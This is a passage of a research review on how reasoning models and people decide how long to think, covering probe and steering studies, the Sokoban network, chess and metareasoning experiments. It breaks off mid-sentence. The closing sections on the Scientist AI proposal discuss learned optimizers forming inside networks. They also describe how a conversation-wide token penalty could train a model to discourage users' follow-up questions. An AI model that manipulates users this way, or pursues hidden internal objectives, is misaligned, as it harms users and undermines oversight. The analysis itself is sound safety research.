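2. Software cuts each trace before some of the occurrences of "Wait" and has the model give a trial answer. As in DEER, the probabilities of the answer's tokens determine the confidence score.
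3. The software adds a sentence to the partial trace that ends "my confidence in the answer so far is".
4. The model learns to complete that sentence with the score, as a percentage rounded up to a multiple of two.

Only the percentage counts towards the training loss, so the model isn't rewarded for short traces or trained to end its reasoning. The process repeats for up to eight rounds with new problems. Afterwards the model answers questions normally and doesn't state its confidence unless asked.

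The table gives averages over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and code.

| Model | Accuracy before and after training | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.1%, 65.2% | 11.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 60.8%, 60.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4%, 69.5% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.4%, 70.8% | 11.1% |

The changes in accuracy were not statistically significant. To test whether confidence itself mattered, Hosseini and colleagues repeated the procedure with other targets in place of the confidence scores. In the shuffled version, each partial trace received another trace's score.

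| Training target | Change in tokens, Gemma | Change in tokens, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −11.7% | −9.7% |
| Shuffled confidence | −0.1% | +4.0% |
| Position in the trace | −7.3% | +1.3% |
| Whether the trial answer is right | +5.9% | −2.9% |

Training on shuffled scores produced no savings, so the savings didn't come just from additional training or from practice at writing percentages. Learning to report position helped Gemma but not Nemotron. Learning whether the trial answer was right did surprisingly little, given that the chance of being right is the value of answering now. If the models were comparing that value with the value of continuing, a better estimate of it should have helped them decide. But a right-or-wrong label is also a noisier target than a graded score, which may explain the difference.

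Confidence is nevertheless a useful cue to the value of further reasoning. Before training, Nemotron had little to gain on average from continuing once its confidence was high. Yet it made little use of this cue, and often continued after its confidence reached 0.95, in many traces for more than 10,000 tokens.

Training may have strengthened an internal confidence signal that already influenced stopping. Raising and lowering that signal directly in the trained model would test this explanation, but a positive result would support only a learned rule driven by confidence. Confidence contains some information about value, so such a rule would meet a weak form of grade 1. Grade 2 requires a variable that tracks the gain from continuing even when confidence stays the same.

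### A puzzle network that paces

The Sokoban network is a simpler example of how a network can obtain more computation. It has 1.29 million parameters and carries its activations from one move to the next, so it can keep improving its plan while it moves. It loses 0.1 reward for each move, and gains 1 for placing a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level.

The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. This looks wasteful, but Taufeeque and colleagues found several signs that it gives the network time to plan:

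- Most circles begin within the first five moves, when a wrong push can make the level impossible to solve.
- The network's plan for the boxes is worse at the start of a circle than at the same point in other games. Its F1 score is 51, compared with 68.
- During a circle, this score improves by 0.96 points per move, compared with 0.60 at other times.
- If the network receives six steps of computation before its first move, about three-quarters of the early circles disappear.

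The researchers also replaced circles with the same number of idle steps. In at least 60 percent of levels, the network then followed its original path for at least 30 moves, so it had apparently needed the computation rather than the movement.

They then trained new versions that could stand still for a penalty between 0.05 and 0.10. Versions with a smaller penalty stood still more often and circled less. The total number of steps spent standing still or circling stayed about the same, so halving the penalty didn't lead to more thinking. That could be optimal if additional planning was rarely worth between 0.05 and 0.10 per step. The result doesn't show that the network weighs the penalty as it plays, because each version trained under its own penalty and could have learned a suitable habit.

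A rough estimate from the paper's figures suggests that more planning would have been worthwhile, on average, for the original network. On levels of medium difficulty, each additional percentage point of levels solved came with about 0.19 more reward as training progressed. Six extra steps of computation raised the share solved by 4.7 points, which would be worth about 0.90 in reward, more than the 0.60 that the usual penalty would subtract for those steps.

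However, the network was trained on easier levels. It solved 99.3 percent of test levels of that kind, and solving the rest would have added less than 0.20 to its average reward. A habit suited to the easier levels would therefore make it plan too little on harder ones. A poor estimate of the value of planning could have the same effect.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for value estimates directly. During training, the network learned to predict its total future reward, and a probe could recover this prediction almost perfectly. The researchers suspect that the probe mostly counted the squares the player would still cross. Either way, the prediction estimates how well the game is going, not how much another step of planning would improve it.

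Researchers found no separate values for alternative plans in the network. A probe for whether the network was circling scored 31, compared with 13 for a baseline that always predicted yes. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't produce several plans and choose the one with the highest value.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of the same network, identifies what many of its activations represent. The activations are arranged in channels, and each channel forms a map of the board. Many of them, called path channels, directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later in the game. They help explain how the network stores a plan, but they represent moves, not what more planning is worth.

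The network could pace by following a simple rule, such as not pushing a box until the plan for that box has settled. Training would have made it respond to an unfinished plan with harmless moves. The evidence shows that the network uses its plan and that pacing improves that plan, but it doesn't establish any of the three grades for the value of further planning.

### Varying the gain while holding the cues fixed

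In these studies, the gain from more computation tends to change with difficulty, confidence or position. A stronger test would hold those cues fixed, vary the gain, and look for an internal variable that follows the gain and controls stopping. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes assigning reasoning budgets at random to measure the gain.

Zhou and colleagues have measured much of what such a test would need. They took 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer and generated four new continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, but the losses were concentrated in a few problems. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer.

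Comparing traces of different lengths can be misleading, because easy problems tend to finish early and the traces still running at 4,000 tokens belong mostly to harder ones. Starting every continuation from the same partial trace avoids this problem. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points, even though the traces that kept running became 8.5 points more accurate. A probe trained on the pooled traces could learn to associate long traces with wrong answers, even though the extra reasoning was helping.

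A researcher could hold difficulty fixed by using two partial traces on the same question. They should have the same length and the same measured confidence, as in this invented example:

| State of the trace | Chance of a right answer now | Chance after 1,000 more tokens | Net value at 0.00005 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to finish a useful calculation | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Repeating an unsuccessful argument | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.03 |

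Finding such pairs would take many samples. The standard error of the estimated chance of success can be as high as 0.25 with four continuations per state, which is too large to separate these two states reliably. With 100 continuations, it is at most 0.05. Testing 1,000 states with 100 continuations each would take about 100 million tokens if each continuation were 1,000 tokens long.

Many of the useful pairs would probably come from traces whose current answer is wrong. *VERS* (2026) reports an experiment on 387 questions where a model gave a candidate answer partway through its reasoning. Ending the reasoning there and having the model write its answer lowered accuracy by 3.9 points overall, and by 7.1 points on the questions where the candidate was wrong.

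Researchers could also deliberately change the gain from continuing. When Zhou and colleagues inserted the false corrections described earlier, continuing went from losing 5.6 points to gaining 61.4. The question stayed the same, but the insertion may also have changed the model's confidence, so researchers would have to select cases where it didn't.

The next step would be to train a probe to predict the measured gain and test it on new pairs. The probe should distinguish the two states in each pair, which probes for difficulty, confidence or position couldn't do. Success would establish grade 1 under much better controls.

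Steering would then show whether the network uses the variable, though a change in trace length wouldn't be enough to show that it does. The method in *VERS* steers a model by editing explanations of its activations, and it cut the reasoning after the candidate answer from 2,388 tokens to 588 with almost no change in accuracy. Something inside the model therefore affects the length of its reasoning but has little effect on accuracy.

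The test should use a model that receives the penalty per token as an input. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point and 1,000 more tokens would raise the chance of getting it by 0.10. The model should then stop once the penalty exceeds 0.0001 points per token. The researcher would set the internal variable to the level it has when the gain is 0.30. If the network uses that variable as an estimate of value, the stopping threshold should rise to 0.0003. If the value of a right answer then doubles, the threshold should double to 0.0006, even if the model never trained with different values. That would be strong evidence for grade 2, because a stored table of thresholds for each penalty wouldn't adjust to the new value.

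Grade 3 would require a separate variable for each of several options, such as checking the answer, starting again and stopping. Swapping the values of two options should reverse the model's preference between them.

Accuracy may not be the right measure of gain for every model. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* notes that a model might favor features of long responses that are unrelated to correctness. Its internal variable could then fail a test based only on accuracy because it tracks the reward the model learned to pursue. Researchers who know the training reward should therefore measure the gain in that reward as well. A negative result would still leave some doubt, since a simple probe can miss an estimate spread across many activations.

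## Whether models and people stop when more thinking stops paying

A network that budgets by difficulty alone should think for a long time about every hard problem. One that estimates the value of computation should do so only when more thinking is likely to help, and should stop early on problems it is unlikely to solve. Researchers can look for this difference in behavior without examining the network's activations.

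The test can provide better evidence against a value estimate than for one. Giving up early on hopeless problems would rule out a policy that responds only to difficulty, but a learned rule could also give up early by responding to signs of being stuck, as CoDE-Stop does. Persisting on hopeless problems would count against a value estimate only if the network had learned that computation is penalized.

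### Successful and failed attempts at the same problem

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with six reasoning models on three tasks, using data that other researchers had released. The tasks were visual puzzles about patterns in grids (H-ARC), physical and social inferences from short stories (INTUIT), and judgments about relations with two possible answers (Cortes).

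Wang distinguishes registering difficulty (working longer on harder problems) from allocating effort (deciding how to distribute further work once a problem has proved difficult). Two agents could rank the same problems identically by time spent even if only one abandons unpromising attempts.

On H-ARC, the models responded to difficulty somewhat as people did, writing longer traces on the puzzles that took people longer. The correlations were between 0.16 and 0.30 for the five models that Wang could compare. To study allocation, Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. The analysis used the logarithm of duration, which turns differences into ratios, so that people's times in seconds could be compared with the models' trace lengths in tokens.

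| Task | Human successes compared with failures | Model successes compared with failures | Difference in a joint analysis (log units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | 27% longer | 21% shorter | −0.66 |
| INTUIT | 11% longer | 28% shorter | −0.41 |
| Cortes | 52% longer | 36% longer | −0.97 |

The H-ARC difference of −0.66 (95 percent confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50) means that the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for models as for people. On INTUIT, the human difference was not statistically significant by itself, but the gap between people and models was significant.

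Action records from H-ARC suggest that some people gave up early and others kept trying. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, the median participant edited the grid 16 times, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The number of edits accounted for about half of the extra time on successful attempts. The models' failed traces contained more phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" than successful traces of similar length.

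The Cortes result is harder to interpret. When Wang analyzed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both, but the joint analysis reversed the result for models. That analysis assumes that a problem that slows people slows models in the same proportion. The human sample, with about 20,000 trials, largely determines the size of the adjustment for difficulty. If a problem is much harder for models than for people, the models' extra difficulty can look like persistence. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task.

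The main weakness in all three tasks is that each model attempted each problem only once, so the analysis compares different models on the same problem. One model might solve a puzzle in 8,000 tokens while another fails after 12,000. Wang adjusted for each model's usual length, but not for a puzzle being especially hard for one model. The results therefore don't show that a single model writes more when it fails than when it succeeds on the same problem.

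The human data have a similar gap, because they don't identify the participants. Conscientious people may take longer and succeed more often, which would produce the human pattern even if nobody adjusted their effort to their chance of success.

Some of the models' pattern may also have little to do with budgeting. DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning stage, wrote longer responses on Cortes when it was wrong too.

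### A good policy can fail slowly

Long failed attempts wouldn't prove that a policy was bad, even if each model made repeated attempts. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model can solve a problem at all. If it can, each block of reasoning has a 50 percent chance of producing the solution. The model recognizes a solution when it finds one, and a solution is worth 1.

The first block succeeds with probability 0.25. Each failure makes it more likely that the model can't solve the problem, so the next block's chance of success falls to 0.17, then 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03. The best policy is to continue until this chance drops below the charge for a block.

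| Charge per block | Blocks before giving up | Average blocks when successful | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 | 1.3 | 38% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 1.7 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 6 | 1.9 | 49% |
| 0 | Never gives up | 2.0 | 50% |

Failed attempts last longer than successful ones at every level of penalty on computation, even though the policy is optimal. When there is no penalty, the model should continue to its length limit on every problem it can't solve.

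If developers reward a model only for right answers, training doesn't penalize computation, apart from any limit on length. The model may learn to keep thinking because that was optimal under the reward. Its users then pay for the extra tokens. A network that perfectly estimated the value of computation under its training reward would waste their money in the same way, so the waste doesn't show that the model lacks such estimates.

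An optimal policy can also produce the human pattern. In the earlier example with two blocks of reasoning, the first block showed whether the approach worked, and the model stopped if it didn't. Right answers took 1.7 blocks on average and wrong ones took 1.1. How long failed attempts run depends partly on how early it becomes clear that they are going badly.

Wang offers two explanations for the difference between people and models. Models may predict more progress from further work than people do, or they may predict the same progress but give less weight to the effort. Only the first is a difference in forecasting, and durations alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

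### How much reasoning changes the answer

A more direct measure of waste is how much a model writes after its answer has stopped changing. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measured this by cutting reasoning traces after every sentence and having the model answer immediately. They tested several Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B on multiple-choice questions, numerical problems, search queries and choosing software tools. About half of the reasoning tokens came after the answer last changed. On three harder sets of questions, including AIME 2026, the share ranged from 32 to 67 percent.

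The researchers describe this as an upper bound on what an ideal stopping rule could save. One reason is that a model can't know in advance that its answer will never change again. Suppose an answer has a 0.90 chance of being right, and a check of 400 tokens would catch and correct half of the errors. The check raises the chance of a right answer by 0.05. If each token carries a penalty of 0.00005, the total penalty is 0.02, so the check is worthwhile every time. Yet in 95 percent of cases it leaves the answer unchanged and counts as waste.

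The amount of apparent waste also depends on the effort setting. Datta and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at two levels and reported the tokens written after the last change, with their share of the trace:

| Task | High effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 584 tokens, 47% | 284 tokens, 36% |
| Numerical answers | 824 tokens, 40% | 307 tokens, 25% |
| Search queries | 37 tokens, 19% | 9 tokens, 16% |
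| Tool selection | 577 tokens, 53% | 170 tokens, 50% |

At medium effort, the model wrote 51 to 75 percent fewer tokens after its last change of answer, and these tokens made up a smaller share of the trace on every task. The model therefore cut this late reasoning more than the rest. It could do this either by estimating what further reasoning is worth or by following a separate learned rule for each effort setting.

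The models' activations contain information that could shorten traces further. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether the current answer matched the final one, and stopped the reasoning when the probe was confident. On Qwen3-4B this saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percent. A single probe trained on all four tasks did about as well as separate ones. The model evidently doesn't fully use this information to decide when to stop. But as with Settle, a forecast that the answer will last isn't an estimate of the value of more reasoning.

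Counting answer changes doesn't show whether the changes are improvements. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the accuracy of two 32-billion-parameter models on 60 AIME problems, at imposed budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Software added the word "Wait" if a model tried to finish early, and ended the reasoning when the budget ran out.

The tested version of DeepSeek-R1 rose in accuracy from 28.2 percent at 500 tokens to 37.8 percent at 2,000, an average of 3.2 percentage points per 500 tokens. It peaked at 55.8 percent at 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9 percent at 16,000.

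How much of this reasoning is wasteful depends on the penalty for each token. At a penalty of 0.00005 per token, 500 more tokens must add 2.5 points of accuracy to be worthwhile, and the best of the reported budgets is 2,000 tokens. At a fifth of that penalty the best budget is 8,000 tokens, and with no penalty it is 12,000. A model trained without a penalty could therefore write 12,000 tokens per problem without making a mistake by the standard of its training. Only reasoning beyond 12,000 tokens, which lowered accuracy, would be a mistake whatever the penalty.

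The evidence for that decline is weak. A fall of 0.9 points on 60 problems is about half a problem. The paper describes one deterministic run per problem at each budget, but then accuracy could change only in steps of 1.7 points, and a score of 55.8 percent would be impossible. Its counts of changed answers don't match the accuracy figures either. From 8,000 tokens onward, it lists 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, which would be a net loss of 18 problems out of 60. Accuracy rose by about one point over the same range.

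Zhou, Ling and colleagues also looked at traces that grew long without intervention. Accuracy was 54.2 percent for traces of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47.3 percent for traces of 12,000 to 16,000, but the longer traces probably came from harder problems.

On MATH-500, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens on the easiest problems and about 7,500 on the hardest, so a rule that adjusts the token budget to difficulty would often work well there.

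### Assigning budgets at random

Wang proposes an experiment that would measure what persistence achieves. Researchers would run the same model on the same problem many times, randomly assigning a token budget to each run. When the reasoning ended or the budget ran out, they would obtain a final answer by the same procedure in every case. The quantity of interest is

p(correct | do(B = b), model, item),

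which is the chance of a right answer when researchers set the budget B to b. The "do" marks the difference from ordinary data, where the model chooses the length and tends to write more when it is struggling. Random assignment prevents the difficulty of an attempt from influencing its budget.

An invented example shows how the results could separate difficulty from prospects. The model is equally likely to solve either problem with 2,000 tokens, so they look equally hard at that point:

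| Problem | Success with 2,000 tokens | Success with 8,000 tokens | Net value of the larger budget at 0.00005 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.29 |

If the model normally writes 8,000 tokens on both, it is responding to their difficulty rather than the difference in their prospects. If it writes 8,000 on A and 2,000 on B, difficulty alone can't explain the difference in length.

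The first result could still reflect reasonable behavior if training didn't penalize the model for using tokens, because a larger budget slightly raises the chance of success even on problem B. Researchers could address this by repeating the experiment with a model that has learned to respond to a token penalty. As the penalty rises, a model that tracks how much it gains from further reasoning should shorten its reasoning on B well before A, whereas a model that tracks only difficulty should shorten both together.

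A token budget can only cut a model's reasoning short, so the proposed experiment can't show what would happen if the model continued past its usual stopping point. Zhou, Ling and colleagues tested this by adding "Wait", but that also changes the text the model is responding to. The experiment also measures the average gain for a problem, while whether the model should continue depends on the gain from continuing its current trace.

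### How people learn to think more or less

Psychologists have gone further in comparing possible mechanisms. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that people predict how well each available strategy would work on a problem and how long it would take. They then tend to choose the strategy with the highest value, where

value = predicted reward − (opportunity cost per second × predicted time).

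The opportunity cost is what the person could otherwise earn with that time, and people estimate it from their recent rate of reward. Suppose a guess earns 2 points in 2 seconds and careful analysis earns 5 points in 10 seconds. If a second is worth 0.2 points, then after subtracting the value of the time, guessing is worth 1.6 points and analysis 3, so analysis is better. If a second is worth 1 point, guessing is worth 0 and analysis −5, so guessing is better. Choosing this way is explicit metareasoning with learned forecasts, much like Re-FORC.

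Lieder and Griffiths compared their model with three older theories. In two of these, SSL and RELACS, people learn which strategy works best on average. In the third, SCADS, people learn associations between strategies and types of problem. Lieder and Griffiths also removed parts of their own model to find out which were necessary.

In their first experiment, 100 participants practiced two ways of sorting lists of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick for short or nearly sorted lists, and merge sort is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. Participants then chose a method for new lists, some of them twice as long as any they had practiced on. They chose merge sort for 82 percent of the long reversed lists, where it was faster, and for 30 percent of the long, nearly sorted lists. 83 percent of participants chose merge sort more often where it was the better method, and the full model did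 so in 71 percent of simulations. SSL and RELACS failed because they ignore the features of each list.

The next two experiments tested whether people adjust how much they think. Participants chose among gambles and could click to reveal the possible payoffs. In one experiment, analyzing the gambles took more time than it was worth. The share of gambles on which participants revealed any payoff fell from 37 to 19 percent, and they earned more points per second.

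The other experiment started with many high-stakes gambles, then made low-stakes gambles the only way to win points. Time spent analyzing low-stakes gambles no longer meant missing better opportunities. Participants analyzed 59 percent of them, up from 49 percent, and made 8 decisions a minute, down from 13.

Only the full model reproduced the changes in both experiments. A version that learned each strategy's net value directly, without predicting reward and time separately, reproduced the increase in thinking but not the decrease. This is the best evidence here that people predict the two separately, which a system must do to recalculate net values when the value of time changes. But a model counted as reproducing a change if it only got the direction right, and people changed their behavior less than the full model predicted.

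The comparison also supports the explicit view less than it seems to. SCADS, the rival closest to a learned mapping from problem to strategy, multiplies each strategy's association with a particular type of problem by a general preference for that strategy. Lieder and Griffiths explain that the general preference often overwhelmed the problem-specific association. SCADS therefore failed partly because of this formula, not because it lacked value estimates. A flexible network trained to choose a strategy directly from a problem's features would represent the amortized view more fairly, but none of the rivals was such a network.

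A simpler theory, SSL, also fitted one older data set better than the full model did, with less than half the squared error. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto had recorded how people learned to choose between a quick rule and a thorough one when the same rule was always best. People may learn simple preferences when those are enough, and use features of the problem when they aren't.

Lieder and Griffiths tested this by mixing problems that called for different rules. Participants made the appropriate choice 76 percent of the time, while a single fixed preference would have been right half the time. However, they were already right 73 percent of the time on the first problem. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that people may have used one general method that worked on both kinds of problem, rather than selecting between strategies.

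People can also adapt without any feedback. In a 1988 experiment by John Payne and colleagues, which Lieder and Griffiths simulated, some gambles had a 15-second limit and others had none, in random order. Participants switched to quicker methods when time was short. This looks like a response to time becoming more valuable, but the participants had years of experience with hurrying and could have already learned a rule for it.

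The speed of such choices doesn't rule out value estimates. Lieder and Griffiths point out that a small neural network could calculate the value of each strategy in a single pass, and suggest that the brain could do this within a fraction of a second.

### Planning routes and playing chess

Route-planning experiments show people's computations in more detail. Participants see a map with rewards and penalties hidden at 16 locations. Before choosing a route, they can click on a location to reveal its reward or penalty, and each click brings a three-second delay. Each click stands for one step of planning, so researchers can compare a participant's whole sequence of clicks with the best possible sequence.

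Across four such experiments, people's clicks were broadly consistent with the optimal strategy and not with any single rule of thumb. However, people tended to examine locations in the order they would reach them more than the optimal strategy does. Calculating that strategy means solving a problem with more than four billion possible states, so participants presumably didn't calculate it. Their good performance could come from estimating value or from switching between several learned rules.

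Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) tested this outside the laboratory in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, using 12.5 million online games. For each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to find the move that looked best after a minimal search and the best move after a much deeper one. The benefit of computation is the difference in estimated chance of winning between the two moves. It is zero if the deeper search leaves the choice unchanged, however complicated the position is.

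Players thought longer when the benefit was greater. In games where each player had ten minutes, average thinking time rose by about 6.7 seconds as the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4. In one-minute games it rose by 0.67 seconds. The relationship was somewhat stronger among better players.

Players can't know the benefit of thinking before they think, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit a player might expect. This expected benefit is high when several moves look similar and a deeper search could change their ranking. It predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Even in positions where deeper search did not change the move, players thought longer when the expected benefit was higher.

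The researchers also calculated how much a player's chance of winning fell as the clock ran down. The fall became steeper as the player used more time, and it depended on how much time was left. From this they derived how long a player should be willing to think for a given benefit. Players' average thinking times had the same general shape as this rule. They rose with the benefit, but less and less steeply, and they rose more in slower games.

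Russek and colleagues say that these results don't identify the process behind players' decisions. Difficulty could explain part of the pattern, since people generally take longer to choose among more options or options closer in value. Players thought longer when computation was more beneficial, which shows that they budget sensibly on average, but both views predict this of experienced players.

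The players' departures from the optimal rule give a better clue to the mechanism. Under that rule, thinking time should depend only on the benefit of thinking, the position and the time remaining. But within each type of game, time remaining affected thinking time less than it should have, and players thought for different lengths of time in different types of game even when all three factors were the same. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may remember a rough average thinking time for each type of game and reuse it.

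That would be a human version of the stored table of thresholds. Giving players an unfamiliar time limit could test this. Players who rely on remembered averages should at first think for about as long as they do under the most similar limit they know, while players who estimate the value of time should adjust from the first few moves.

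## Whether learned budgeting brings in a utility-guided controller

Some researchers hope to build AI that predicts and explains but pursues no goals of its own. Such a system would still have to decide how long to work on each question. If training rewards it for doing this efficiently, and if doing so requires estimating and comparing what different computations are worth, training might produce a utility-guided controller, a component that chooses among options by comparing their scores on an objective represented inside the system.

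### Computation in the Scientist AI

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the research organization he founded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model that generates causal theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The paper treats agency as a combination of intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and no goals.

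Exact probabilities would require averaging over every possible explanation, so the inference machine is a neural network trained to approximate the average. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and the network can then answer each question quickly.

Because quick answers can be wrong, especially on unfamiliar questions, the proposal adds a stage that runs for a variable time and generates explanations, arguments and proofs. One suggestion is to train this stage with a GFlowNet, a network that learns to generate objects with probability proportional to a score. Explanations would score well if they were short and reduced uncertainty about the answer. This resembles the reward De Sabbata and colleagues used, which balanced the benefit of a reasoning trace against its length. The proposal therefore already includes the kind of training that raises the worry.

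A GFlowNet samples good options without always taking the best one. If two explanations have scores of 3 and 1, it generates them 75 and 25 percent of the time. But developers can widen the gap between scores by lowering a temperature setting. If this raises both scores to the fourth power, they become 81 and 1, and the network generates the better explanation 99 percent of the time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that such changes can turn GFlowNets into approximate optimizers.

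*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the design. Its central network, the Predictor, can answer at once or use a trained Explainer, which proposes statements relevant to the question. For a mathematical conjecture, these might be the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates how likely the statements are to be true, and the system averages its answers over several sets of statements.

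The paper doesn't specify when the system should use the Explainer or how many sets it should sample. Its closest guidance is a rule for outside tools, such as databases and simulations. If a learned component selects the tools, it should be judged by the Predictor's accuracy, not by any effect on the world. That rule would permit a controller that compares computations by their value, as long as it measures value by accuracy.

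A penalty on computation is harder to fit into the design. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective minimized only by the exact probabilities given the data. If developers added a penalty per token, the best-scoring Predictor would use fewer tokens and be somewhat less accurate. To meet the requirement, they would have to apply the penalty elsewhere, such as to the Explainer or the program that runs both networks.

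### What counts as an optimizer

In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They were concerned that training could produce an optimizer inside a network, with an objective its developers never chose. Because the definition depends on internal structure, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though people optimized its shape to keep water in a bottle.

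AI safety researchers also distinguish direct from amortized optimization. A direct optimizer evaluates possibilities anew in each situation, as a chess program does when it searches a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer has learned a mapping from situations to responses, and reward affects it only by shaping that mapping during training. For example, a developer with a program that scores replies could optimize directly by having a language model write 100 replies and keeping the best, or could amortize the optimization by training the model on the scores until its first reply is usually good.

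Direct and amortized optimizers may fail differently. With more computation, a direct optimizer can find responses unlike any it produced before. An amortized optimizer depends on how well its learned mapping generalizes, so its behavior should stay closer to what training covered.

This distinction doesn't quite match the one between explicit and amortized metareasoning. It counts Q-learning as amortized because the network learns its value estimates in advance. But a network that predicts the values of stopping and continuing, and chooses the higher one, is doing explicit metareasoning. Such a network is also a borderline case under Hubinger's definition, since comparing two options is hardly a search.

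Critics doubt that much about a system's safety follows from calling it amortized. Almost any behavior, including a dangerous agent's, can be described as a learned mapping. A network may also learn to do direct optimization internally, because search is sometimes the best way to produce the right response. Defenders of the distinction between amortized and direct optimization answer that one pass through a network has a fixed number of steps, which leaves little room for search. The critics respond that nobody knows what structure a search needs, and that language models aren't limited to one pass. Models read back the tokens they write, so a reasoning trace gives them thousands of passes.

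Another concern is hybrids, in which a search program chooses among options that a learned network proposes or scores. Re-FORC and ZIP-RC are small examples. Their learned parts greatly reduce the computation the search needs, so amortization can make direct optimization more practical.

Other commenters warn against the opposite mistake of inferring search from goal-directed behavior. Large-scale training could produce many rules of thumb that together look like the pursuit of a goal. The counter in the two-option problem is a tiny example of optimal behavior without search.

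### The argument and its premises

The worry about budgeting can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. Good budgeting requires estimates of what computation is worth.
2. A network that makes and compares such estimates contains a utility-guided controller.
3. A utility-guided controller is a form of agency.

If all three are true, training a system to budget well makes it partly agentic, whatever its developers intended.

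The explicit and amortized views disagree about whether good budgeting requires value estimates. The theorems about capable agents don't prove that a network must contain such estimates, and experiments with probes and steering haven't established that any network uses them. Developers could avoid the issue by giving every question the same budget. In the two-option problem, the best fixed budget lost only about a fifth of the benefit of the best stopping rule. That loss might be acceptable in a system built mainly for safety.

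Using a value estimate doesn't always make a network a utility-guided controller, either. A grade 2 network may only compare its estimate with a fixed threshold, as a thermostat does with temperature. The definition of a utility-guided controller requires comparing scores for several options, which a network does only at grade 3.

The comparison must also take place inside the network. In Re-FORC and ZIP-RC, ordinary code makes the comparison, so anyone who calls these systems agentic can point to the lines that do this, and a developer can change them.

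Even at grade 3, a network may not represent an objective. Suppose it outputs scores of 0.65 for continuing and 0.60 for stopping. It might calculate these scores from a forecast of accuracy and a penalty per token, or it might have memorized them for states of that kind. If it memorized them, the scores reflect the training objective, but the network has no separate representation of accuracy or the penalty that it could apply to a new option.

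### Is a stopping controller an agent?

One argument against calling the budgeting component an agent is that it can only stop or continue a calculation, and its objective concerns only its own answer and the tokens used to produce it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, call a system agentic to the extent that it has all three of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. With only two options, the component has almost no affordances.

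Its goal-directedness is less clear. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* defines a system as goal-directed if it favors one outcome in its environment over another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess engine qualifies because it favors winning, even though its environment is only a board. A standard classifier, trained to assign high probability to the correct labels, doesn't qualify, but one trained to give double weight to an arbitrary class does.

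A stopping controller has something in common with both classifiers. Like the standard one, it is trained for accuracy, but somebody also chose its penalty per token, which favors shorter calculations. Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariance, meaning that no training signal may depend on the consequences of releasing the Predictor's answers. Penalizing the token count doesn't break this rule, because the count is settled before anyone reads the answer.

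However, a token penalty that covers the whole conversation can teach a model to influence what its user does next. Suppose training gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.00005 for each token in the conversation, and a follow-up question usually takes 2,000 tokens. An answer that discourages the follow-up avoids a penalty of 0.10. If that answer is five percentage points less likely to be right, it loses only 0.05 in expected reward, so training favors it. Fornasiere and colleagues require a training signal that concerns only the accuracy of the current answer, which would rule out such a penalty.

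The controller's options can also widen. Once "continue" includes searching the web, running code or asking a person, deciding to compute more means deciding to act. The controller could still compare expected accuracy with expected tokens, as before, but be able to do much more. This is why the 2026 design's rule about tool selection matters. The rule limits the objective, but a tool call made only for accuracy can still have side effects.

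Another worry is that a network could reuse the controller. Training might produce a general mechanism that takes scores for any set of options and selects the option with the highest score. If another part of the network later supplied scores for possible effects on the world, the same mechanism would select among those effects. The Predictor would already have much of what this requires, because it must be able to forecast the consequences of actions, including releasing its own answers.

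However, picking the larger of two numbers is easy for a neural network, so learning to do it for stopping would remove only a small obstacle to a utility-guided controller. It is harder to learn scores that rank states of the world by desirability, and learning when to stop doesn't provide them. The danger would be greater if training rewarded budgeting together with success at tasks in the world, because this would encourage the network to learn both the ranking and a shared way of acting on it.

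Bengio and colleagues discuss learned optimizers inside the Predictor, though not ones that control computation. They don't claim that training can never produce one. Instead, they argue that causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that Predictors with the right pattern of errors are rare. Their theorem limits the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor to

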